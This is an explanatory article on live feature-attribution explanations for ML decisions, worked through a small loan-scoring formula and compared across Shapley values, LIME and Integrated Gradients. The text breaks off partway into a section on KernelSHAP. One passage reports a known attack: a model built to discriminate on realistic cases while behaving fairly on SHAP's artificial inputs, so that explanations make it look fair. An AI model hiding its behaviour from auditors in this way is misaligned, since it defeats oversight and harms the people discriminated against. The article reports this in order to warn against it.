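# Live feature-importance and decision-rationale reports for the people who use machine-learning systems

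## What a live explanation shows, and who reads it

A live explanation is an account of a machine-learning prediction, shown to the reader at the same time as the prediction. A bank clerk who opens a loan application sees a credit score and, next to it, the entries in the applicant's record that lowered the score. A cardiologist sees a patient's risk of deterioration together with the blood values it is based on. The techniques that produce these displays belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people.

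A *feature* is one measured fact about a case, such as an income, a potassium level or the amount of a card payment. The model uses the features to compute a number, called the *score* or prediction. A decision also requires someone to set a *cut-off* and choose an action for each side of it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype warning system for heart failure in which the model gives each patient a percentage risk, and a risk above 67% triggers an alert to the cardiologist. Users can move that threshold to limit alarm fatigue. Moving it changes which patients trigger an alert but doesn't change any risk score. An explanation of a score therefore covers only part of a decision, because it leaves out the cut-off and what the person in charge does next.

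### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

> Score = 620 + (income − 40) − (utilisation − 30) − 25 × late payments − 20 more if there is a late payment *and* utilisation is above 60

Income is in thousands a year. Utilisation is the percentage of available credit that the applicant already uses. The bank approves applicants who score 600 or above. One applicant has an income of 35, utilisation of 70 and one late payment. Her score is 620 − 5 − 40 − 25 − 20 = 530, so the bank refuses her.

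The last 20 points depend on two features at once, so a late payment does not always lower the score by the same amount. It takes 45 points off this applicant's score, but would take only 25 off the score of an applicant with utilisation of 50. Large models can contain many such interactions.

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, call an explanation *local* if it concerns a single prediction and *global* if it describes the behaviour of the whole model. Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a credit model that puts half its weight on income overall, although credit history decides one application. The loan formula behaves the same way. If incomes among the bank's applicants run from 20 to 150, income can move a score by 130 points, more than utilisation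 can, and a global summary might well list income first. For the refused applicant, income accounts for 5 of the 90 points she lost, so a clerk who explained her refusal from the global list would mislead her.

Anyone who has the formula can read this model directly. Arya and colleagues call such a model *directly interpretable*, with a small decision tree as their example. A model made of hundreds of trees needs a *post-hoc* explanation, which a separate method computes after training. According to Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a directly interpretable model can perform as well as an opaque one where the data are well structured and the features meaningful. Organisations often pick the opaque model anyway, because it predicts better on their data, takes less manual work or comes ready-made. Most post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so their explanations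 can miss corner cases or misdescribe what it computes.

### The readers and their questions

Four people have business with the applicant's score, and they want different things from an explanation of it.

- The clerk who handles the application, the *operator*, asks: does this score make sense for this person, or should I send it for review?
- The applicant asks: why did the bank refuse me, and what would have to change?
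- The manager asks: does the model rest on sound factors in most cases, and is the cut-off in the right place?
- The auditor asks: can the bank reconstruct this decision afterwards, and does the system comply with the law?

In the loan scenario that Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) describe in *Interpretable to Whom?*, the employee who faces the customer communicates the decision, but more senior staff have set the logic behind it. Such a clerk may be able to read an explanation but have no authority to act on it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) assigns operators the question of *what* a system is doing, and leaves *why* to auditors and the people affected by the decisions. That division suits a clerk who types in data and passes on results, but it works poorly for a fraud analyst who has the authority to overrule the model and so needs to know why it flagged a payment.

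These readers' interests also conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk rating, but the lender, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, may worry that a very clear answer lets her game the system.

Job titles are at best a rough guide to what someone needs from an explanation. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that a label like "consumer" fits both a doctor and a patient, who bring different medical knowledge to the same output. One person's needs also change over time. A doctor may want an overview of the system while learning to use it, and later want the reasons for one patient's score. Liao and Varshney therefore start from users' questions. With collaborators, they interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications and sorted more than 50 user questions into nine categories. Five of these matter most for a single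 case: why the system made this prediction, why it didn't make another, how to get a different one, what could change without altering the result, and what would happen if a given input changed.

### What "live" adds

A live explanation has to be ready by a deadline. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) use the example of a bank's fraud detector that has 200 milliseconds in total to prepare the features, score the payment and generate the explanation. If the score passes the threshold, the bank either blocks the payment automatically or sends it to an analyst. At the accuracy they assume, about three in ten flagged payments are genuine, and the analyst has to find those. The bank is a representative profile, not an actual deployment, so the figures are only illustrative.

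*Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a commercial service that returns a prediction and its feature attributions in response to a single request. A *feature attribution* is a number that measures how much an input moved the prediction up or down. According to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, the caller can turn explanations on or off for each request, so a bank could ask for them only when it needs them.

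A live explanation also has to make sense without an analyst there to interpret it. Earlier explanations were read mainly by engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release, according to interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Such readers know what a chart's axes mean. But when Haas and colleagues showed three kinds of explanation to 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians, seven were at some point unsure how to read the chart of contributions. "I don't know what a SHAP value is", one cardiologist told them. (SHAP is the family of methods and software behind many such charts.) A brief explanation from the interviewer cleared up the confusion over labels and units. There is no interviewer on a ward or at a bank counter, so the wording on the screen has to make the labels and units clear.

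### Six ways to explain one refusal

The bank could show any of the following for the refused applicant. The past borrowers in the fifth row took out their loans before the bank adopted the model.

| Output | What the reader sees | Question answered | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution bars | Starting point 620. Utilisation −50 ▬▬▬▬▬▬▬▬▬▬ Late payment −35 ▬▬▬▬▬▬▬ Income −5 ▬ Score 530. | Why is the score 530? | What would bring approval; why the cut-off is 600 |
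| Ranked principal reasons | "Main reasons for refusal: 1. High use of available credit. 2. Late payment on record." | Which few factors counted most against her? | How much each counted; how far she would have to improve |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved this application if your credit utilisation had been 20% instead of 70%." | What would have changed the decision? | What other changes would do; whether she can make this one |
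| Rule | "We refuse every applicant with utilisation above 60%, at least one late payment and an income below 95,000." | What could change without altering the result? | Which condition matters most; what happens outside the rule |
| Similar past cases | "Income 36, utilisation 72, one late payment: defaulted. Income 33, utilisation 66, one late payment: defaulted. Income 37, utilisation 68, one late payment: repaid." | How did loans to people like her turn out? | What the model responded to in her case |
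| Written rationale | "You use 70% of your available credit and have one late payment. These two facts did most to bring your score down to 530; we require 600. Your income had little effect." | Why, in ordinary language? | Whether the wording matches the calculation |

The bars start from an applicant with an income of 40, utilisation of 30 and no late payments, who scores 620. Real systems often compare a case with a *reference population* instead. The bars for utilisation and the late payment each include 10 of the 20 points she loses to the two jointly, which is how Shapley values would split them. A Shapley value is an input's average effect on the prediction over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

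The principal reasons are accurate, but she could act on either one and still be refused. If she cleared the late payment from her record and changed nothing else, she would score 575. If she kept the late payment and lowered her utilisation to 30, the level at the starting point, she would score 590. The counterfactual gives a target that works, utilisation of 20, but it is one of several. Utilisation of 45 with no late payment would also bring her to exactly 600. A counterfactual describes what would have happened and does not commit the bank to approving her later. It becomes *recourse* when the bank offers it as advice that she can carry out and then rely on.

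Falling outside a rule doesn't guarantee approval either. At a utilisation of 60, the rule in the table no longer covers her, but her score is 560.

Haas and colleagues found misreadings of this sort in their interviews. Some clinicians mistook a table of separate counterfactuals for a sequence of steps. Others could not tell where the thresholds in a rule came from. Even with the contribution bars, which most preferred, participants asked for the normal range of each blood value. One cardiologist found the 83% risk on the screen of little use by itself and cared more about how far the risk had risen.

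Explanations that cite similar cases vary most in usefulness from one reader to another. Arya and colleagues recommend them for a loan officer who wants to check that a recommendation is justified. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) describes an example refusal, which cites a resemblance to "Person B", as possibly useful to an engineer but of little or no value to the applicant. Both judgements are reasonable, because the officer knows what a run of defaults among comparable borrowers implies, while the applicant learns only that she resembles people she doesn't know.

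### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can sound right and still misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model responded to, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for keeping the two strictly separate.

Most people would find this explanation plausible: "The bank refused the loan because her income is too low for the amount she asked for." But it is unfaithful, because the amount is not in the formula and an income of 40 instead of 35 would have raised her score only to 535. The statement "With utilisation of 60 instead of 61, she would score 21 points more" is faithful, since the formula gives 560 against 539, but it is not very plausible because it looks like a programming error.

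Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending, reads a convincing explanation and believes it reflects the model's reasoning. Their second hypothetical shows that an explanation can help users without being faithful. A system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them.

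Researchers can measure plausibility by asking users. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that a model is readable by design needs the same testing. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the example of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more heavily than others. Several researchers had treated these as self-explanatory until later studies cast doubt on that view. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation of a complex model loses some information, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful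 enough for the case at hand.

### When the data change

A model carries over patterns from past cases, and new cases may differ from them. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives is a *distribution shift*. Three kinds matter here:

- *Changed inputs*: the mix of feature values changes while each combination still carries the same risk, as when the bank starts lending to students and the average income falls.
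- *Changed outcome rates*: the share of borrowers who default changes, while defaulters as a group and repayers as a group keep the same mix of features as before.
- *Concept drift*: the same inputs come to mean a different outcome, as when lenders everywhere cut their credit limits and utilisation of 70 stops being a sign of distress.

Fraud detection is especially exposed to these shifts because fraudsters change their methods in response to being caught. Mestre and colleagues warn that the resulting shift invalidates older profiles of which features matter. A single explanation may not reveal such a shift. In the loan example, none of the three shifts changes the formula, so the applicant's bars, measured from the same starting point, would still be −50, −35 and −5 even if people with her record had begun to repay their loans.

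## Feature attribution: dividing a prediction among its inputs

The refused applicant scored 530, 90 points below an average applicant's 620. Seventy of those points are easy to assign to a single field. The other 20 are a joint penalty for high utilisation and a late payment, and can be divided between the two in many ways. A feature attribution method needs a rule for dividing such points and something to compare the applicant with. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method relies on assumptions of this kind, and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions behind it.

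### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for a similar problem in game theory, in which several people earn a sum together and want to divide it according to what each contributed. If they join the group one at a time, each person's arrival raises the group's earnings by some amount. That amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley's rule credits each person with the average over every possible order of arrival.

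Applied to a model, the rule treats each input as a person and the prediction as the group's earnings. The calculation starts from the average applicant (income 40, utilisation 30, no late payments) and switches one field at a time to the refused applicant's value. Switching income always lowers the prediction by 5 points. Switching utilisation lowers it by 40 points if the late payment isn't on the record yet and by 60 if it is. Each situation arises in three of the six possible orders, so utilisation gets the average, −50. The late payment lowers the prediction by 25 or 45 points, again in three orders each, so it gets −35. The three values add up to −90.

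The general formula uses *n* for the number of inputs, *S* for a set of inputs already switched, and *v*(*S*) for the score at that stage. The Shapley value of input *i* is a sum over every set *S* that leaves out *i*:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in score when *i* joins *S*. For utilisation, *S* can be any of four sets: no inputs, income alone, the late payment alone, or both.

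> ⅓ (580 − 620) + ⅙ (575 − 615) + ⅙ (535 − 595) + ⅓ (530 − 590) = −50

Shapley values have four properties that no other division has in combination. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give them as follows:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the whole difference, here −90.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs that contribute equally to every set get the same value. Applied to the joint penalty by itself, this gives utilisation and the late payment 10 points each.
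- *Dummy player*: an input that never changes the result gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if the bank adds the scores of two models together, an input's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two models.

Early work on linear regression applied the rule by training a separate model on every subset of the inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided the retraining by keeping a single model and averaging its predictions over values of the missing inputs from the training data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, a starting value plus one number per input. Within that form, only Shapley values always add up to the prediction and are also *consistent*, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present,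 its attribution doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025), a tutorial for practitioners, uses the same formula. The usual starting value is the model's mean prediction over a dataset.

These proofs take *v* as given, so they don't settle what score to assign to an applicant whose income is "not yet known", and most of the disagreements below concern that choice. But some critics object to the rule itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions whether linearity suits models that aren't sums. Its example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and each average zero. If two inputs have the values 10 and 1, the prediction is 10 and each input gets 5, although one is ten times as large as the other. Knowing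 either input alone leaves the expected product at zero, so the whole 10 counts as joint and the rule splits it equally.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a different objection that applies even to exact Shapley values. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the decision. An irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables and warns that people who rely on these values may look at the wrong causes of a prediction.

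Suppose, for example, that a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half have savings, independently of each other, so the bank approves 75% of them. For an applicant with a guarantor but no savings, the guarantor gets +0.375 and the lack of savings gets −0.125, which together raise the starting value of 0.75 to 1. Her guarantor is enough by itself, so savings are logically irrelevant to her approval. The −0.125 correctly reflects that a lack of savings lowers an applicant's chances when nobody knows whether she has a guarantor, but it would mislead a clerk who took it to mean that her lack of savings counted against her in this decision.

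The quantity to divide is also a choice. Many credit models output a probability of default instead of points. Aas and colleagues note that if a method divides the probability, the sum of a few contributions can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Dividing the *log odds* (the logarithm of the probability of default over the probability of repayment) avoids this, but few people can interpret a contribution in log odds. Aas and colleagues consider the choice more practical than mathematical.

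### Choosing whom to compare her with

The first contribution chart compared the refused applicant with the average applicant. The bank could equally compare her with people it only just approved. Suppose they typically have an income of 41, utilisation of 50 and no late payments, and so score 601. Utilisation now rises only from 50 to 70, which lowers the score by 20 points without the late payment and by 40 with it. Its contribution is the average, −30. The late payment still contributes −35 and becomes the first reason.

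| Reference | Starting score | Income | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (40, 30, 0) | 620 | −5 | −50 | −35 |
| Just-approved applicant (41, 50, 0) | 601 | −6 | −30 | −35 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 610 | +35 | −80 | −35 |

The model, the applicant and her score of 530 are the same in all three rows. The third row uses a reference that Sarpong and Commey find in many implementations of gradient methods, which include Integrated Gradients, described below. Income is zero in this reference, so her income of 35 appears to count in her favour. Such a reference may be reasonable for an image, where zero means a black pixel. It produces a poor explanation here because a bank's typical applicant has some income.

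The reference should match the reader's question. Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research which found that people explain events by contrast, asking why one thing happened rather than another. The first row shows why the applicant scored 530 rather than 620, but the second shows more directly why the bank refused her rather than approved her. American credit rules allow lenders to use either comparison to select the reasons in a refusal notice. A fraud analyst would probably want a comparison with ordinary payments by the same kind of customer. The bank has to keep its chosen reference on record, because without it nobody can reconstruct why one factor came first. It also has to check that the reference hasn't gone out of date.

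Most systems use many reference cases. They compute the applicant's values against each one and average the results, which is different from comparing her with one average person. For example, suppose four reference applicants all have an income of 40 and no late payments, and their utilisation is 10, 10, 10 and 90. Their average utilisation is 30 and their average score is 620, exactly like the average applicant above. But the refused applicant's values against the four are −5, −47.5 and −37.5 instead of −5, −50 and −35. The results differ because, in the comparison with the person at 90, a late payment lowers the score by 45 points in any order, since utilisation is already above 60. A comparison with the average applicant, whose utilisation is only 30, leaves this case out.

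The starting score can also differ. Suppose the reference population has two members, both with an income of 40. One has utilisation of 10 and no late payments, and scores 640. The other has utilisation of 90 and one late payment, and scores 515. Their mean score is 577.5, but the formula would give their average member, with utilisation of 50 and half a late payment, a score of 587.5. Nobody can have half a late payment, and both real members score 62.5 points away from the mean. Kumar and colleagues note that, more generally, an average used as the "expected" score may be one that no informed person would expect.

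Common values also receive less credit than rare ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two numbers, each either 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%, then when both are 2, the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Other researchers had called this a violation of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it sensible because a value close to its average does little to explain an unusual result. Users of a loan display may not foresee that if everyone in the reference population had one late payment, the applicant's one late payment would get zero, however heavily the model penalised it.

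### Two meanings of "removing" an input

When the reference is a whole population, the method needs a rule for which people may supply the missing values. For example, it may have to calculate an expected score given only that the applicant's utilisation is 70.

An *interventional* method fills in her income and late payments with values from anyone in the population, whatever their utilisation. A *conditional* method, sometimes called observational, uses only people whose utilisation is also about 70. If those people tend to have more late payments than others, the conditional method gives a lower expected score. Sarpong and Commey treat the comparison with one fixed person as a special case of the interventional method. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which Aas and colleagues describe as very rare in real data.

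Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them. The model returns *x*₁. The second input, *x*₂, is an exact copy of *x*₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For a case where both are 1, the expected predictions are:

| What the method knows | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
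| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Learning *x*₂ changes nothing under the interventional method, because *x*₁ could still be 0 or 1, but it reveals *x*₁ under the conditional method. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of an input's effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. The interventional values are therefore 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, while the conditional values are 0.25 each.

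Janzing and colleagues consider the second answer wrong because the model doesn't read *x*₂, so changing *x*₂ alone can't change the output. In their view, an attribution concerns the effect of a program's inputs on its output, and finding that effect requires setting one input by hand and leaving the others unchanged. The interventional method does this, which breaks the link between the input and everything that usually goes with it.

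According to Aas and colleagues, *v*(*S*) should be the best available guess at the prediction for someone when only the inputs in *S* are known, which means using the correlations between inputs. They fitted a model of mortgage default to 28 features of customers' bank transactions, sorted correlated features into twelve groups and explained individual customers' predictions with both methods. For one customer, the same group reduced the predicted risk most under the interventional method and raised it most under the conditional method.

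The history of the SHAP software adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that inputs are independent, which yields interventional values. Aas and colleagues tried to fix the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong.

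Neither side's simulations settle the matter, because each assumes its own side's definition of the correct value. In one test with ten inputs and skewed data, Aas and colleagues report an average error of 1.18 for the original method and 0.20 for their best alternative. But they measure error against the conditional values, so the test shows only that interventional values are a poor approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found the interventional values more accurate. But they defined the correct value as each coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, which is the interventional value for a linear model.

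It is better to choose according to the purpose of the explanation, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. They then set the features to their averages one by one, in ranked order, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result almost follows from arithmetic, because setting an input of a linear model to its average removes exactly its interventional value. But it still matters to an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to, because attributing the prediction to a field the model never reads would not help her.

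Their second case was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug, where the scientist cares about the biology and would accept any model that captures it. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had not picked. But the researchers recommend training a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, then using interventional values. This worked about as well and took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

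A bank's auditor may also find conditional values useful. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the inputs the model used. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, an auditor could use the same calculation to detect other fields acting as proxies for it. On a refusal notice, however, the conditional method would list an input that the model never used. The interventional method is therefore the better default for live explanations of a particular model's decisions, and Chen and colleagues say the same of most uses of explainable AI.

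Kumar and colleagues accept neither method as a general solution, and their objection to conditional values applies even when the values are easy to compute. Suppose the bank's file records the late payment twice, once from its own books and once from a credit bureau, and the two fields always agree. Under a conditional method, knowing either field means knowing both. If all other unknown fields take the average applicant's values, utilisation now gets −53.3 instead of −50. Each late-payment field gets −15.8, or −31.7 for the pair instead of −35. The duplicate leaves the bank's scores unchanged, but it shifts some of the attribution from late payment to utilisation, an unrelated fact, and makes each late-payment bar less than half as long as the original.

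Aas and colleagues suggest showing one total for each group of correlated features, since ten related fields may matter a great deal together even if none of them makes a top-ten list. That would help with the length of the bars, but it wouldn't restore the original split, because the pair's total has changed too.

Another option is to use causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines an input's contribution as the change in the average prediction when someone actively sets that input, including any indirect effect through other inputs. If losing income leads people to use more credit, the method attributes part of the effect of credit utilisation to income. This requires a causal model of the applicants' circumstances, which a lender may not have. Kumar and colleagues consider a similar proposal's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

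### Impossible inputs and missingness bias

The main drawback of the interventional method is that it makes the model score people who couldn't exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the first two. If the method keeps the first two and draws the third from someone else, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. The training data contained no such case, so the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate, yet that output goes into the explanation of an ordinary case. The same problem would arise with a loan model that uses both the number of late payments and the months since the last one, because the method would create applicants who have no late payments but are recorded as having made one three months ago.

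Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues report an attack in which researchers built a model that discriminated when given realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that a SHAP method generates, so the explanations made the model look fair.

Methods that fill gaps with a fixed placeholder, such as a black patch in an image, can skew the model's predictions in a consistent direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this *missingness bias*. In their main example, a model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the image but left the tumour visible, the model's prediction changed to "healthy". An attribution method that relied on this prediction would credit the tumour diagnosis to irrelevant tissue.

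They measure the bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another. Here it compares how often the model chooses each class on inputs with random gaps and on complete inputs, and it is zero when the frequencies are equal. If a loan model refused 50% of complete applications but 80% of those with gaps, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A bank can run this check before release, using the same fill-in values as its live explanations.

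Existing remedies fill the gaps with more realistic content, retrain the model on incomplete inputs or change the model's design. Sridhar and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy that leaves the model alone and applies a linear correction to its output scores. They fit the correction so that the corrected answer for an incomplete input matches the model's answer for the complete one. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, medical exam questions and three medical tables, and often did as well as the more demanding remedies. The models for the tables were ensembles of decision trees of the kind many lenders use. On brain scans, the correction also helped LIME and SHAP identify features that were enough by themselves to sustain the prediction.

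Using the correction in a live system calls for caution. An attribution method measures how predictions change when it removes inputs, and the correction makes the outputs change less. If the missing input was decisive, the prediction should change. A linear correction of the output scores is too simple to hide every such effect, but the resulting explanation describes the corrected model, not the original one the bank uses to make decisions.

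### LIME: a simple formula fitted around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approaches the problem by approximation. Instead of averaging over orders, it looks for a simple formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. In Lundberg and Lee's description, the method has four steps:

1. Describe the case as a row of switches, one per input. "On" means the applicant's own value and "off" means a substitute. For a text, "off" deletes a word; for an image, it replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring patches.
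2. Create variants by turning some switches off, and have the model score each one.
3. Give each variant a weight, with more weight for variants closer to the original case.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, with a penalty that keeps the formula simple. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The loan example has three fields that can each be switched on or off, which gives eight variants. Here, switching a field off sets it to the average applicant's value and divides the variant's weight by four. With no penalty for complexity, the best-fitting formula starts at 632.8 and subtracts 5 for income, 56 for utilisation and 41 for the late payment. It gives the applicant a score of 530.8 instead of 530. The three attributions add up to −102, although she is only 90 points below the average applicant, because the formula starts at 632.8 instead of the average applicant's score of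 620.

The choice of weights affects these numbers considerably. With equal weights for all eight variants, utilisation and the late payment get −50 and −35, and the formula gives the applicant a score of 535. As the weights concentrate on the closest variants, the two values approach −60 and −45. She would gain 60 points by fixing only her utilisation, or 45 by fixing only the late payment. A narrow LIME explanation is therefore closer to showing what one change would do from her current position, while a Shapley explanation is closer to showing how she came to be 90 points below the reference.

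Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular choice of weights makes this procedure return Shapley values. These weights force the formula to be exact for the complete case and the case with every switch off. With three inputs, the remaining six variants count equally, and the result is again −5, −50 and −35. LIME's usual weights are chosen by judgement and don't guarantee that the attributions add up.

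Aas and colleagues illustrate the remaining difference with a driver's predicted crash risk. Shapley values explain why it differs from the average risk of all licensed drivers, while LIME explains why it differs from the average risk of similar drivers. Lundberg and Lee found that Shapley values matched people's explanations of simple models better than LIME did. This supports the plausibility of Shapley values but doesn't by itself make them more faithful.

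### Integrated Gradients: following a line from the reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in 2017 for neural networks, whose output usually changes smoothly as the inputs change. The method measures slopes. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. The gradient at the applicant's own position isn't enough, because a model may already have levelled off there, so the method collects gradients along a route:

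1. Choose a reference case, here called the *baseline*.
2. Move from the baseline to the actual case in a straight line, changing all inputs together and in proportion.
3. At each point on the line, measure the gradient for every input.
4. Average each input's gradients and multiply by the total change in that input.

Janzing and colleagues give the formula, in which *x*′ is the baseline, *x* the case and α the fraction of the way travelled:

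> Attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

This method works poorly on the loan formula. Along the line from the average applicant, the gradients give −5 for income, −40 for utilisation and −25 for the late payment, a total of −70. They miss the other 20 points, which the formula subtracts in one jump when utilisation passes 60, because a jump has no slope to measure. Ensembles of decision trees consist entirely of such jumps, so lenders who use them need a different method.

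Suppose the bank replaces the jump with a penalty that grows smoothly: 20 × late payments × ((utilisation − 30) / 40)³. The refused applicant still loses 20 points to it and still scores 530. Integrated Gradients gives income −5, utilisation −55 and the late payment −30, which adds up to −90. The Shapley values are −5, −50 and −35, as before. The smooth penalty rises steeply towards the end of the line, and Integrated Gradients attributes most of that rise to utilisation. The Shapley calculation uses only cases in which each field has either its old value or its new one, so the points in between don't affect it.

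If each input is one dimension of a box, the reference is at one corner and the applicant is at the opposite one. Each order in the Shapley calculation is a path along the edges of the box, and the method averages over all such paths. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Janzing and colleagues cite a theorem that the methods meeting four basic requirements, including that attributions add up and that an unused input gets zero, are all averages over paths of this kind. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The diagonal still passes through impossible cases, such as an applicant with half a late payment at its midpoint.

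| Method | What each number measures | Does it add up to the gap from the reference? | Income, utilisation, late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, average applicant | Average effect of switching an input, over all orders | Yes | −5, −50, −35 |
| LIME, with the weights above | Effect of an input in a simple formula fitted near the case | Not in general | −5, −56, −41 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed formula | Average slope on the way from the baseline, times the change | Yes, if the model has no jumps | −5, −55, −30 |

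All three methods rank utilisation first for this applicant, but they differ by as much as 11 points on the late payment. Labelling the numbers "importance" on the screen would hide that difference. A label such as "points lost compared with an average applicant" is more informative and is accurate for the first row.

### Causes, advice and mistakes

Even a correct attribution describes only the model. Janzing and colleagues argue in causal terms, but the causes they consider are only the values entered into the program, and the effect is only its output. Causes outside the computer may be different. Someone who loses a job may run up a card balance and later default, in which case the job loss caused both. The balance is still a valid warning sign, and −50 correctly describes how the model uses it, but the number is not evidence that using credit makes people default. Sarpong and Commey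 call confusing a feature's effect on the model with its effect in the world a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

People also can't rely on a large attribution as advice about what to change. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-input model whose score is highest when the input is 1 and falls on either side. The average score is 0 and a person at the peak scores 2, so the input gets an attribution of +2. Since 1 is above the average input, she might conclude that raising it further would help, but any change would lower her score. In the loan model, an applicant who treated the attribution as advice would get the direction right but the amount wrong. Utilisation has an attribution of −50, but reducing it to 30 would gain the applicant 60 points.

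The clerk also can't tell from an attribution whether the refusal was right. Kumar and colleagues list questions that people hope to answer with these numbers, such as whether a field contains an error or whether the model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. The numbers may prompt someone to investigate, but the answer has to come from elsewhere. If the applicant's utilisation was really 7 and someone typed 70, the chart would still show −50 for utilisation, which would accurately describe how the model treated the figure it received. With the correct figure she would have scored 613, and the bank would have approved her.

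## Computing attributions within a response deadline

The refused applicant's Shapley values required eight scores, one for each subset of her three fields. Each additional input doubles the number of scores, so a model with 20 inputs needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) reports that the exact calculation took 66 milliseconds per case for a small neural network with 12 inputs, but was infeasible on a credit dataset with 23. The 11 extra inputs multiply the number of subsets by 2,048, so at the same pace each applicant would take more than two minutes.

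A live system therefore has to sample the subsets or use a shortcut that suits the type of model. Sampling can still be too slow. A method that tries 2,000 subsets and fills in the missing inputs from 100 reference cases runs the model 200,000 times for one explanation. If each run takes 10 microseconds and they run one after another, the explanation takes two seconds. The fraud detector in Mestre and colleagues' example has only 200 milliseconds for the whole transaction.

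### KernelSHAP and its sampling error

KernelSHAP is the sampling version of Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression. It works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs:

1. Draw subsets of the inputs at random.
2. For each subset, copy the applicant's values for those inputs into every reference case, score the results and average them.
3. Find one number per input, so that the numbers for each subset add up as nearly as possible to the change in the average score. All the numbers together must add up exactly to the full gap from the reference.

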